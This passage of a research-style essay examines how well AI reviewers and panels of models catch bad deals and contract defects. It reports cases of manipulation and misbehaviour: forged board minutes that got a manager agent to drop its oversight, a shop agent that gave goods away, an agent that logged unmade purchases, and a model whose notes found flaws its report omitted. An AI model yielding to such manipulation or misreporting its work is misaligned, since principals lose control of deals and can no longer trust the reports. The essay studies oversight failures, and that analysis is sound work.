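Newer models also judge better when they have a written list of checks. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, had AI agents work simulated days in office jobs and graded them on specific checks, such as whether they had made a promise that needed someone else's approval. An AI judge with the written checks agreed with two human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 workdays. The researchers then gave five models records of workdays without the checks and asked only whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the days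 that the judge had marked as failures.

The models often saw the mistake and approved of it. In one task, an agent at a television station offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. The five models each reviewed the two failed workdays three times, and all 30 verdicts were favorable. In 19 of them, the model described the offer and defended it. Across the failed checks that human reviewers had rated as fair, the models did not mention the lapse in 47% of cases and called it correct in 39%. A review of this kind, done without a list of checks, would have approved most of the failed workdays.

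A checklist only covers what someone thought to include. The checks in *CoworkerBench* came from people who knew where each task's trap was, but no one running an office snack shop would think to list a check for onion futures. A more general rule might have worked, such as looking up the law before agreeing to any new type of contract. For a negotiated deal, a principal could require the reviewer to answer a fixed set of questions about every clause, including what it costs in the worst case and who can end it, and then to look for anything the questions don't cover.

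### Forged board papers and a late stop

Anthropic also lent the shop to *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tested it for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The paper's columnist Joanna Stern wrote an account of the test, which the Greek news outlet To Vima republished. For the first week, the shopkeeper worked alone on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and nearly 70 journalists could message it. They talked it into setting all prices to zero and buying a PlayStation 5, which it gave away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

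Andon Labs and Anthropic then switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the manager. The manager stopped the giveaway, and for a while the shopkeeper refused price cuts and special requests. Because both changes happened together, the improvement may have come from the newer model rather than the manager. Then a reporter, Katherine Long, sent the shopkeeper forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the manager's power to approve deals and halted all for-profit sales. The shopkeeper told the manager, and after the two agents discussed the news, the manager accepted it and everything was free again.

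Long persuaded the manager that it no longer had the authority to object, so she didn't have to get a bad deal past its review. The manager heard about the forgery from the agent it was supposed to supervise, and it apparently had no reliable way to ask its real owners whether the board existed. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the shopkeeper may have lost track of its goals because too much conversation had accumulated in its working memory, which would be a problem for a manager on any model.

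At Anthropic's office, the shopkeeper had already held a staff vote on what to call the new manager, and an employee convinced it that the vote was about who should have the job. It declared him the winner, and the people overseeing the project had to take the job back. Similarly, a delegate that can choose who reviews its deals may be persuaded to choose the counterparty.

By 2026 the shop was running better, with less need for a manager's approval. Backlund says in the Latent Space interview that the shopkeeper is better at avoiding prices that are too low on the latest Sonnet model. The manager now mostly runs new projects of its own, such as a mystery box. Backlund also describes a recent purchase that the manager wanted to make itself. It told the shopkeeper in a chat message not to buy the item, but the shopkeeper had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the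 order had gone through. Nothing in the payment system held the order when the manager objected. The manager complained that this was the third time.

Andon Labs had seen a stronger safeguard work a year earlier, when a person still had to make the final purchases. Its 2025 safety report describes customers who copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Because of that safeguard, the company placed no order.

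Before a *Fortune* conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to break a newer Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, but lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. Lichtenberg doesn't say whether a second agent checked Vendo's decisions, so it may have rejected the letter simply because it was a better buying agent. The false records would have misled any reviewer that relied on the agent's own notes.

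## Panels of models from different developers

A manager running on another developer's model would have helped Anthropic's shop only if the two models made different mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly measured how much models' mistakes differ, mostly on exam questions and grading tasks with already agreed right answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, came closest to testing a panel. Nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A typical hard case would be whether "a man is playing guitar on a stage" implies that he has an audience. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Kohli then repeated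 the test on two more sets of 1,000 items, with each item again labelled by 100 people.

### Nine models worth about two votes

On the first set, the models' individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, close to the 0.4 in the earlier calculations, and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs.

Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey statistics. If each vote has an error with variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. If *k* votes have a correlation of φ between every two of them, their average has the larger variance (*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that would be as reliable as the *k* correlated ones:

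*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models in Kohli's panel provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five of them would provide about 1.95, and no number of models at this correlation could provide more than 1 / 0.391 = 2.56.

On the first set, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated nine models with the same individual weaknesses but independent mistakes, their majority was right about 94% of the time. On the other two sets, the panel scored 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best member on each scored 84.2% and 91.2%. But a principal wouldn't know in advance which model is best, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Qwen on the second set, so the fairer comparison may be with an average member, which was right on 67.5% of the first set.

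Weighting the votes hardly helped. One standard method estimates each model's reliability from how often the others agree with it. It lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%, presumably because models that share a mistake make each other look reliable. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, raised the panel's accuracy to 72.2%. Across the three sets and a fourth, in which the models chose the better of two chatbot replies, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A third method, which gave less weight to models whose errors overlap, closed about a fifth of the gap on one set and did worse than a plain majority on another.

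### The same votes under the any-objection rule

All nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, one would expect all nine to be right on about 29 items and wrong on practically none.

If every item had been a hidden concession and every wrong answer had meant missing it, a majority vote would have missed 28% of the concessions and the any-objection rule 5.1%. If every item had instead been a harmless term and every wrong answer had meant objecting to it, a majority vote would have stopped 28% of the terms and the any-objection rule 71%. Real reviewers would probably raise fewer false alarms, since these sentence pairs were unusually contentious. But a panel of nine that catches most concessions will also produce many disagreements for someone to settle.

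For this purpose, "two effective votes" understates the panel's value. Two independent reviewers who each missed 32.5% of concessions, the average error rate here, would both miss 10.5% of them, about twice the share missed by all nine of Kohli's reviewers. The effective-votes formula measures how reliable an average is, but the any-objection rule misses a concession only when every reviewer does.

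The data fit the second of the two earlier models of correlated misses better than the first. If reviewers sometimes all behave as one, as in the first model, nine reviewers with these error rates would all be wrong on 12.7% of items. If items range smoothly from easy to hard, as in the second, all nine would be wrong on 4.7% of items and right on 28.8%. The observed figures were 5.1% and 29.0%. So on this material, each additional reviewer would still catch something, but less than the one before.

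Some of the 51 shared failures may not be real mistakes. Thirty-six came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most, and in 22, fewer than half of the people had chosen the answer marked correct. A contract question, such as whether a clause obliges the buyer to pay, usually has a more definite answer than a question such as whether a guitarist has an audience. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared failures, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

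People make shared mistakes too. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and calculated that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set, which corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison somewhat favors people because their majority defines the correct answer, so any view that the models share and most people reject counts as a correlated error by the models.

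None of the nine models is current any more. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may overlap just as much.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often all the models in a pool fail on the same question. In the largest test, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 330 mathematics problems without answer options. Every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). In a test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, every model failed on five (7.9%).

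Correlations between pairs of reviewers don't determine this rate, as the two earlier models of correlated misses showed and Chen proves in general. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses half of all concessions, and that any two of them both miss a quarter, exactly as chance predicts. In one such panel, all three reviewers miss the same quarter of concessions, and exactly one misses each of the others. In another, three quarters of the concessions are each missed by exactly two reviewers, and nobody misses the rest. Every pair has an error correlation of zero in both panels, but under the any-objection rule the first panel misses 25% of concessions and the second misses none.

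In the mathematics test, a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the AI models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed rate. This gap was absent with only two models and grew as Chen added more. Chen takes it as a sign that some problems defeat all the models for a common reason, which in a panel of reviewers would be a shared blind spot. That explanation fits less well with the smooth range of difficulty in Kohli's data. However, only 17 problems defeated all the models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

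The format of the question made a large difference. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. With options, the models never all failed on the same question. Without them, they all failed on ten (12.7%). A large panel that chooses from a few options will often include a model that guesses correctly. A reviewer that must find the harmful clause and explain the harm is much less likely to succeed by luck.

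A whole panel can also get a yes-or-no question wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 such questions about the features of 300 writing systems to models from four developers. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%. If all four made the same mistake about a defective clause, the panel would not flag it.

### What a change of developer is worth

Several studies have compared models from the same developer with models from different ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also asked one model the same mathematics and science questions repeatedly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. They took verdicts from the models' answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The table gives the error correlations,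 including those from one of the second paper's two kinds of probe.

| | Same model asked again | Same family of models | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury*, mathematics and science | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, mixed questions, mostly easy | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard multiple-choice questions | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | – | 0.36 | 0.26 |

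Using models from different developers lowers the correlation each time, but not by much. The effect can be estimated for three reviewers that each miss 20% of hidden concessions, assuming the smooth range of difficulty that fitted Kohli's panel. With the correlations in the first row, all three reviewers would miss 12.6% of the concessions if they were runs of one model, 9.2% if they were different models from one family, and 8.2% if they came from different families. Most of the improvement comes from using different models, and using different developers adds only a little.

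Averages also don't show which models are most alike. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 for the original nine models to 1.93 for the remaining seven, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

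Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation may not reduce shared misses. If two reviewers have miss rates *p* and *q* and an error correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = *pq* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If two reviewers from one family each miss 20% of problems, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, the chance that both miss the same problem is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally good reviewer from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. If the replacement misses 25% instead of 20%, the chance rises to 9.5%, which eliminates almost all the benefit.

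Pairing models from different families made little difference in these measurements. With one kind of probe, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the other kind, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a principal gains far more by testing particular pairs than by choosing them by developer.

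Chen found a similar trade-off for majority votes. Across all possible groups of three from 15 models, the majority vote on hard questions was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted it. Among models of similar quality, votes by three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than votes over three answers from the best single model. Under the any-objection rule, a weak reviewer can't outvote a strong one, but it can still add false alarms.

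The correlation also depends on the task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, such as how many of something a country has. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, so 30 estimates from 30 different models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family did not make measurably more similar errors than models from different families.

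The highest error correlation comes from a forecasting study. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and Kohli's formula gives 1.2. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

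The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. If three well-informed forecasters each give a 30% chance to an event that then happens, all have an error of −0.7, even if none reasoned badly. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, but removing the questions where Spiro suspected this left the correlation at 0.78. The result is most relevant to contract terms whose harm depends on future events, such as a price tied to an index. Three reviewers that expect the index to stay low would all accept the term.

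### Better models and more similar mistakes

The largest studies found that better models make more similar errors, so shared errors may not fade as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

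These percentages show that when two models both fail, they usually fail in the same way. They don't measure how often both fail, so they are not error correlations. Reviewers that only accept or object can miss a concession in just one way, by accepting it, so all who miss it make the same error. The type of error matters when reviewers explain what a clause does, because two different wrong explanations would at least reveal that something needs checking.

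Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts matching errors. In the set of 71, sharing a developer raised the rate by about two percentage points. The rate was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the larger set, sharing a developer added nearly seven points, and higher accuracy added about five. Accuracy remained a predictor after they accounted for the developer and, in the larger set, for the underlying architecture.

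Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models and a different measure. They measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the more capable models were more alike. All of these models are now old, but in the more recent *LLMs as a Jury*, the benefit of mixing models nearly disappeared on two hard tests when the panel consisted of equally strong frontier models.

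A panel of stronger reviewers can miss fewer concessions even when their errors are more correlated, because each reviewer misses fewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of concessions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 8.8%. If each misses only 5% but the correlation doubles to 0.6, both miss the same 3.1%. However, the second reviewer then catches only 38% of the concessions the first one missed, down from 56%.

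### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort the grades one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This bias remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, and it was generally weaker in the larger judges. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Meta Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

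Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism in the ordinary sense. If a judge would get a question wrong itself, it will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it, and mark the right answer as wrong. In their data, each judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones, and it often overrated models from its own developer the most.

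A reviewer of a negotiated deal may therefore be most lenient towards a delegate that makes the same mistakes. If a principal chooses a reviewer by having one model grade reports from several candidates, that model would tend to favour the candidates that share its blind spots. The reports need to be graded against answers that a person has verified.

Even models with quite different designs may make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. The decision models and three cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged essays, dialogues and other material against written criteria.

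Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the three language models had answered the 84 criteria on which Jev had been most confidently wrong. The models repeated Jev's mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated most of the errors. Combining the judges' votes never clearly beat the most accurate judge.

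Part of the overlap may come from the instructions. The judges read criteria the researchers wrote, while the human raters worked from each test's original instructions, which may have contained conventions that no judge knew about. Human raters also disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors. Using judges with different designs doesn't help when they all work from the same incomplete instructions, as in the snowboard case.

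### Suspected causes

Researchers most often suspect that similarities between models come from shared training data, since all the large developers train on much of the same public internet. The writing-systems study points to this, and Spiro offers some indirect evidence. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated and underestimated the same kinds of events as the models later did. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas, which suggests that the models picked up human biases from text. But the correlation rests on only five data points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

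Similar training methods and architectures may also contribute to matching errors. In the larger dataset of Kim and colleagues, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about eight percentage points more often if they shared a base architecture. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly in models trained to follow instructions. They also examined models with an unusual architecture called Mamba and concluded that it may not be enough to increase diversity. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 when models reasoned step by step before answering, so this did not make the panel more independent either.

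A third route is training on another model's outputs. Perplexity's Decider is a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model, and its published training code uses a model from OpenAI to label some of the examples, though the published material doesn't include the number. The OpenAI model is closely related to one of the judges that later repeated the Decider's errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated link between the two.

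Some of the correlation would exist even between unrelated models, because some items are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. How much of the correlation this explains depends on how difficulty is measured. Kohli measured it by disagreement among people and found that it accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the first set, or 13.5% with finer categories. But the sentences people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for language models. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

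Mistakes in the answer key can also make errors look correlated, because two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong. In the study of numerical estimates, the researchers flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes in the key. Removing those items changed the average shared error by only about 5%, so such mistakes were not its main source.

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with one suspected cause removed, so the relative importance of the causes is unknown. A reviewer trained on a separate collection of contracts might help a lot if training data is the main cause, but it would help much less if the main cause is that certain clauses are inherently hard to understand.

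### Choosing models that fail differently

There is better evidence for choosing among existing models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) developed a way to do this without an answer key. They gave 38 models from 20 providers the same 100 open-ended prompts and ran the responses through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models' responses compress much better together than separately, the models build their text in similar ways. They corrected for response length and the characters used, then checked whether the measure predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

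Selecting panels for diversity reduced errors modestly. Diverse panels of five gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels not selected for diversity. The number of questions that all five models got wrong, which is what matters under the any-objection rule, fell by about 0.4 per 100. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because the available models differ so little from one another.

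In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program learned from past results how to weight the forecasts of 15 models. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', but no extra weight to the most accurate models. A principal who knows the defects in enough past contracts could select reviewers on the same basis.

None of these studies tested training models to be less alike. Goel and colleagues call it a challenging open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Kohli calculates that, under majority voting, halving the average correlation in the nine-model panel to 0.20 would raise the panel from 2.2 to 3.5 effective votes and close roughly half the gap to independent voting.

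A panel's verdicts can reveal only some of the mistakes its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all the judges produces no disagreement, so nobody can identify it from their scores without further assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by asking about each claim and its opposite. For a contract, one could ask two reviewers whether the supplier may raise the price without consent and, separately, whether it needs consent to do so. If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, each has made a mistake, which anyone can see without knowing the correct answer.

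On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but this check could prove only 2% to 11% false. The check fails when both reviewers get the two questions the wrong way round. Their answers are then consistent, so only someone who already knows what the clause does can tell they are wrong.

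## Finding defects planted in contracts

Most of the figures on panels of models come from exam questions, sentence pairs and code, where the models answer a specific question. A contract reviewer has to look for bad clauses without knowing whether there are any. Researchers test this by planting defects in contracts and counting how many the models find. Nobody in these tests was trying to mislead the reviewer, so a real counterparty could make its bad terms harder to spot than the planted defects.

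### Altered contracts

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, started with real commercial contracts and non-disclosure agreements from two public collections. They had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrite individual passages, which produced over 7,500 altered contracts with five kinds of defect:

- ambiguities, such as a second definition of a term that conflicts with the first
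- omissions of something the contract needs
- misaligned terminology, such as two terms used interchangeably for different things
- structural flaws, such as a broken cross-reference
- inconsistencies, such as a duty to store data for five years and a duty to delete it within two

Some defects conflict with another part of the contract and others with US law. In one contract between two internet companies, "Content" originally meant information in any medium, including music, video and software. The altered definition covers "only text and images", but a later section still grants the right to perform the content publicly. Each passage looks normal on its own, so a reviewer has to compare them to see the problem. In another contract, a promise to act in good faith became a promise to attempt to act in good faith.

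A second Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the alterations and kept only clear contradictions. Three researchers then examined a quarter of the collection and accepted 98.6% of the defects as genuine.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested four models, all small or now old. They first asked the models only whether a contract had a defect. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered contracts, but also nearly all the unaltered ones. On the commercial contracts it was right about half the time, no better than chance.

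The models then had to point out the defective passages. A defect counted as found if the model flagged at least one of its sentences. The table gives the miss rates for defects that conflict with another part of a commercial contract.

| Kind of defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural flaw | 43% | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Ambiguity | 49% | 59% | 64% | 72% |
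| Inconsistency | 55% | 59% | 62% | 73% |
| Misaligned terminology | 55% | 69% | 74% | 80% |
| Omission | 59% | 71% | 78% | 81% |

Every model did worst on omissions, probably because an omission leaves no faulty text to notice. The paper doesn't report how often all four models missed the same defect. If their misses were independent, all four would miss 0.59 × 0.71 × 0.78 × 0.81 = 26% of the omissions. If the other three found only omissions that Gemini 2.5 Flash also found, all four would miss 59%. The actual figure is probably between the two.

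About four in five of the passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged in these tests matched no planted defect, though some may have been real flaws in the original contracts. Showing the models a worked example didn't help much. For three of the four models, missed defects mostly rose and unmatched flags mostly fell, although the paper's summary describes the opposite.

The two Gemini models may have had an advantage. A Gemini model wrote the defects, and another discarded any that it didn't recognize as contradictions even when given an explanation, so the test would rarely have included a defect that Gemini models can't understand.

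A hidden concession is also different from a contradiction. The software licence with the five-year renewal term contradicts nothing, so a reviewer could find every inconsistency in *CLAUSE* and still approve the licence.

### Rare clauses

Even a model that is told what to look for has difficulty finding that renewal term. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 real commercial contracts. For each of 41 topics, the models had to extract the relevant passages or answer that there were none. The paper scored the answers from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of relevant passages that a model finds with the share of its extracts that are correct.

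The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.64 overall and about 0.9 on identifying which country's or state's law governs the contract. It scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice needed to stop a renewal. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, did equally badly on these. Models did worse on rare and long clauses, perhaps partly because the scoring gave no credit for incomplete passages.

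A low rate of missed clauses can also be misleading. A smaller Gemma model never wrongly answered that a clause was absent, but it scored only 0.19 overall because many of the passages it returned were wrong or incomplete. Like Gemini, which always answered yes, it would look good in a test that counted only misses but would leave the principal with many useless objections.

### What newer models miss

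Newer models are better at spotting contradictions. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions between distant sections of four long documents, including a software licence and a joint development agreement. For example, one section of the licence capped a party's liability and another removed the cap for data breaches. Nine of the ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions when they read the whole document. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 96%. It had missed only 62% of the inconsistencies in *CLAUSE*, so Fukui's test was probably harder or its scoring stricter.

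By contrast, when five copies of a model each read a few sections and the system combined their findings into one report, the models missed between 74% and 100% of the contradictions, mainly because the two conflicting sections often went to different copies. Some section labels in this test were wrong, so Fukui corrected them and repeated part of the test with Opus 4.7. It found 88% of the contradictions when one copy read the whole document and 15% when the document was split. Commercial AI services may divide long documents in this way without telling the user. A principal should therefore make sure every reviewer on a panel reads the whole draft.

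Sometimes a model noticed a problem and didn't report it. In one run on the licence, Opus 4.7 wrote in its private notes that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", but its final report mentioned none of the four contradictions.

A reviewer can't detect a departure from an agreement it has never seen, even if it reads everything it is given. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) tested this with software designs, which, like contracts, record what people agreed in conversation. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 designs. For example, a developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design said five minutes. The table shows how many defects a Claude Opus reviewer found with and without the conversation.

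| Kind of defect | Design only | Design and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed decision left out | 62% | 95% |
| Conflict with something agreed only in conversation | 0.2% | 98% |
| Defect visible in the design itself | 88% | 87% |

The figure is near zero partly because Farrag had discarded any conflict that a reviewer could detect from the document alone. Reading the conversation made almost no difference to how well the reviewer found the visible defects, so the extra text was not a noticeable distraction. These results are a good reason to give a contract reviewer some record of what the parties agreed. But Farrag's conversations were honest and made each decision clear, unlike a transcript full of a counterparty's arguments. A short list of agreed points, confirmed by the principal, might provide most of the benefit with less exposure to those arguments.

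The most recent result on contracts is less encouraging. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a test based on the Japanese government's model contracts, with checklists of the points a good review should raise. Claude Opus 5.5 covered just under half of them. Many of the points concerned consequences for a start-up, such as whether a clause could obstruct a later sale of the company. A reviewer can understand every sentence of a contract and still miss such a point, so current models would probably miss hidden concessions more often than they miss contradictions.

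### The bottles question

An experiment by two law professors gives a clear example of a shared blind spot. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one clause in each of several real contracts and asked people and AI models to infer its contents from the rest. In one contract, Milo's Tea Company had agreed to buy all the plastic bottles it needed from a manufacturer, CKS Packaging.

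Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute to go with it. The tea company tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for months, but the tea company then refuses to take them. The hidden clause says that CKS may deliver stock it made because of an order or forecast, and charge either current prices or the price of raw materials plus storage.

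The first question was whether CKS could demand payment. The correct answer was yes, because the tea company had given a forecast. Those who got this right then had to choose what CKS could charge:

- either the current market price of $8,950 or materials and storage at $6,400, as CKS prefers (correct)
- either the contract price of $8,516 or the current market price, as CKS prefers
- only the contract price
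- only materials and storage

The models did much worse than people. They answered the first question correctly in 84 runs but got the second wrong in all 84, choosing "only the contract price" 81 times and the second option three times.

The 84 runs that gave the same wrong answer were among 120 runs, 20 from each of six models, so they are not 84 separate pieces of evidence. At least five of the six models must have given that answer, because four could have produced it at most 80 times. The six included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

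Arbel and Hoffman think, plausibly, that the models relied too heavily on the contract's first section, which lists the bottle prices and is the most obvious place to look for one. The models might well have answered correctly if they could have read the hidden clause, so the experiment mainly shows what they assume when a contract doesn't seem to settle a point. Those assumptions matter when a draft really does leave a point open. If the tea company had consulted a panel of these models, almost all of them would probably have answered that it could owe no more than the contract price.

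The same pattern appeared in a larger test with 119 recent contracts, one hidden clause in each, and four possible answers. The six models were right 87% of the time, and all six were wrong on the same five contracts. If their errors had been independent, almost no such contracts would be expected. On two of the five, all six chose the same wrong answer.

Another AI model classified all five clauses as reversing a usual rule of law or business. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. Across the whole set, the models were right on 94% of the clauses that followed the usual rule and 60% of those that didn't. Hidden concessions often depart from the usual rule, so these models are likely to be less accurate on them.

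Expertise can have the same effect on people. Lawyers did worse than people without legal training on the first bottles question. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong assumed that only signed purchase orders counted, which is a common arrangement but not the one in this contract. A panel might therefore benefit from a reviewer instructed to ignore custom and work out what each clause literally permits.

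Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of current models "purchases contestability and replication rather than independent verification". They suggest closer scrutiny when the models disagree, but warn that unanimity isn't decisive when the terms are unusual.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, is one way to estimate how many defects a review panel has missed. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. In contract review, each reviewer's list of defects counts as one catch.

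Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the defects in the contract, and it found 10, then the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different defects, one fewer than the estimated total of 15. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, gives nearly the same total, 13 × 11 / 9 − 1 = 14.9.

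Software engineers have long used this method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. An early study by Eick and colleagues covered 13 software reviews, but nobody could check its estimates because, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out, the true number of defects was unknown.

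The method assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the other finds it. If both reviewers find the easy defects and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. In the earlier example with easy and hard cases, each reviewer misses 20% and both miss the same 13%. With 100 such defects, each finds 80 on average and both find the same 73. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 73 = 87.7. The reviewers have found 87 between them, so the estimate implies that less than one defect remains, when 13 actually do.

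Farrag's data can be used to check capture–recapture against a known total. Farrag compared the combined findings of three single reviews with the report of a five-stage review tool. Both used Claude Opus and were given only the designs. Of the 141 planted omissions, the single reviews found 98, the tool found 76, and 67 were on both lists. From these counts, capture–recapture estimates a total of 98 × 76 / 67 ≈ 111. The two lists contain 107 different omissions, so the estimate implies that about four were missed by both, but the actual number was 34.

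The error is much larger when all three kinds of defect are included. The same calculation then gives an estimated total of 244 defects, with 241 found and three remaining. Farrag had planted 423, so 182 actually remained. Most of these were conflicts with the conversation, which neither reviewer had seen. Capture–recapture can't detect a kind of defect that no reviewer can see, because such defects never appear on any list.

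More runs of the same model don't solve the problem. In the three single reviews, Opus found 79 of the 141 omissions every time and missed 43 every time. If the runs had been independent, they would have had only seven or eight misses in common. Adding different reviewers lets statisticians account for some defects being harder to find than others, but it gives them no direct evidence about defects that nobody found.

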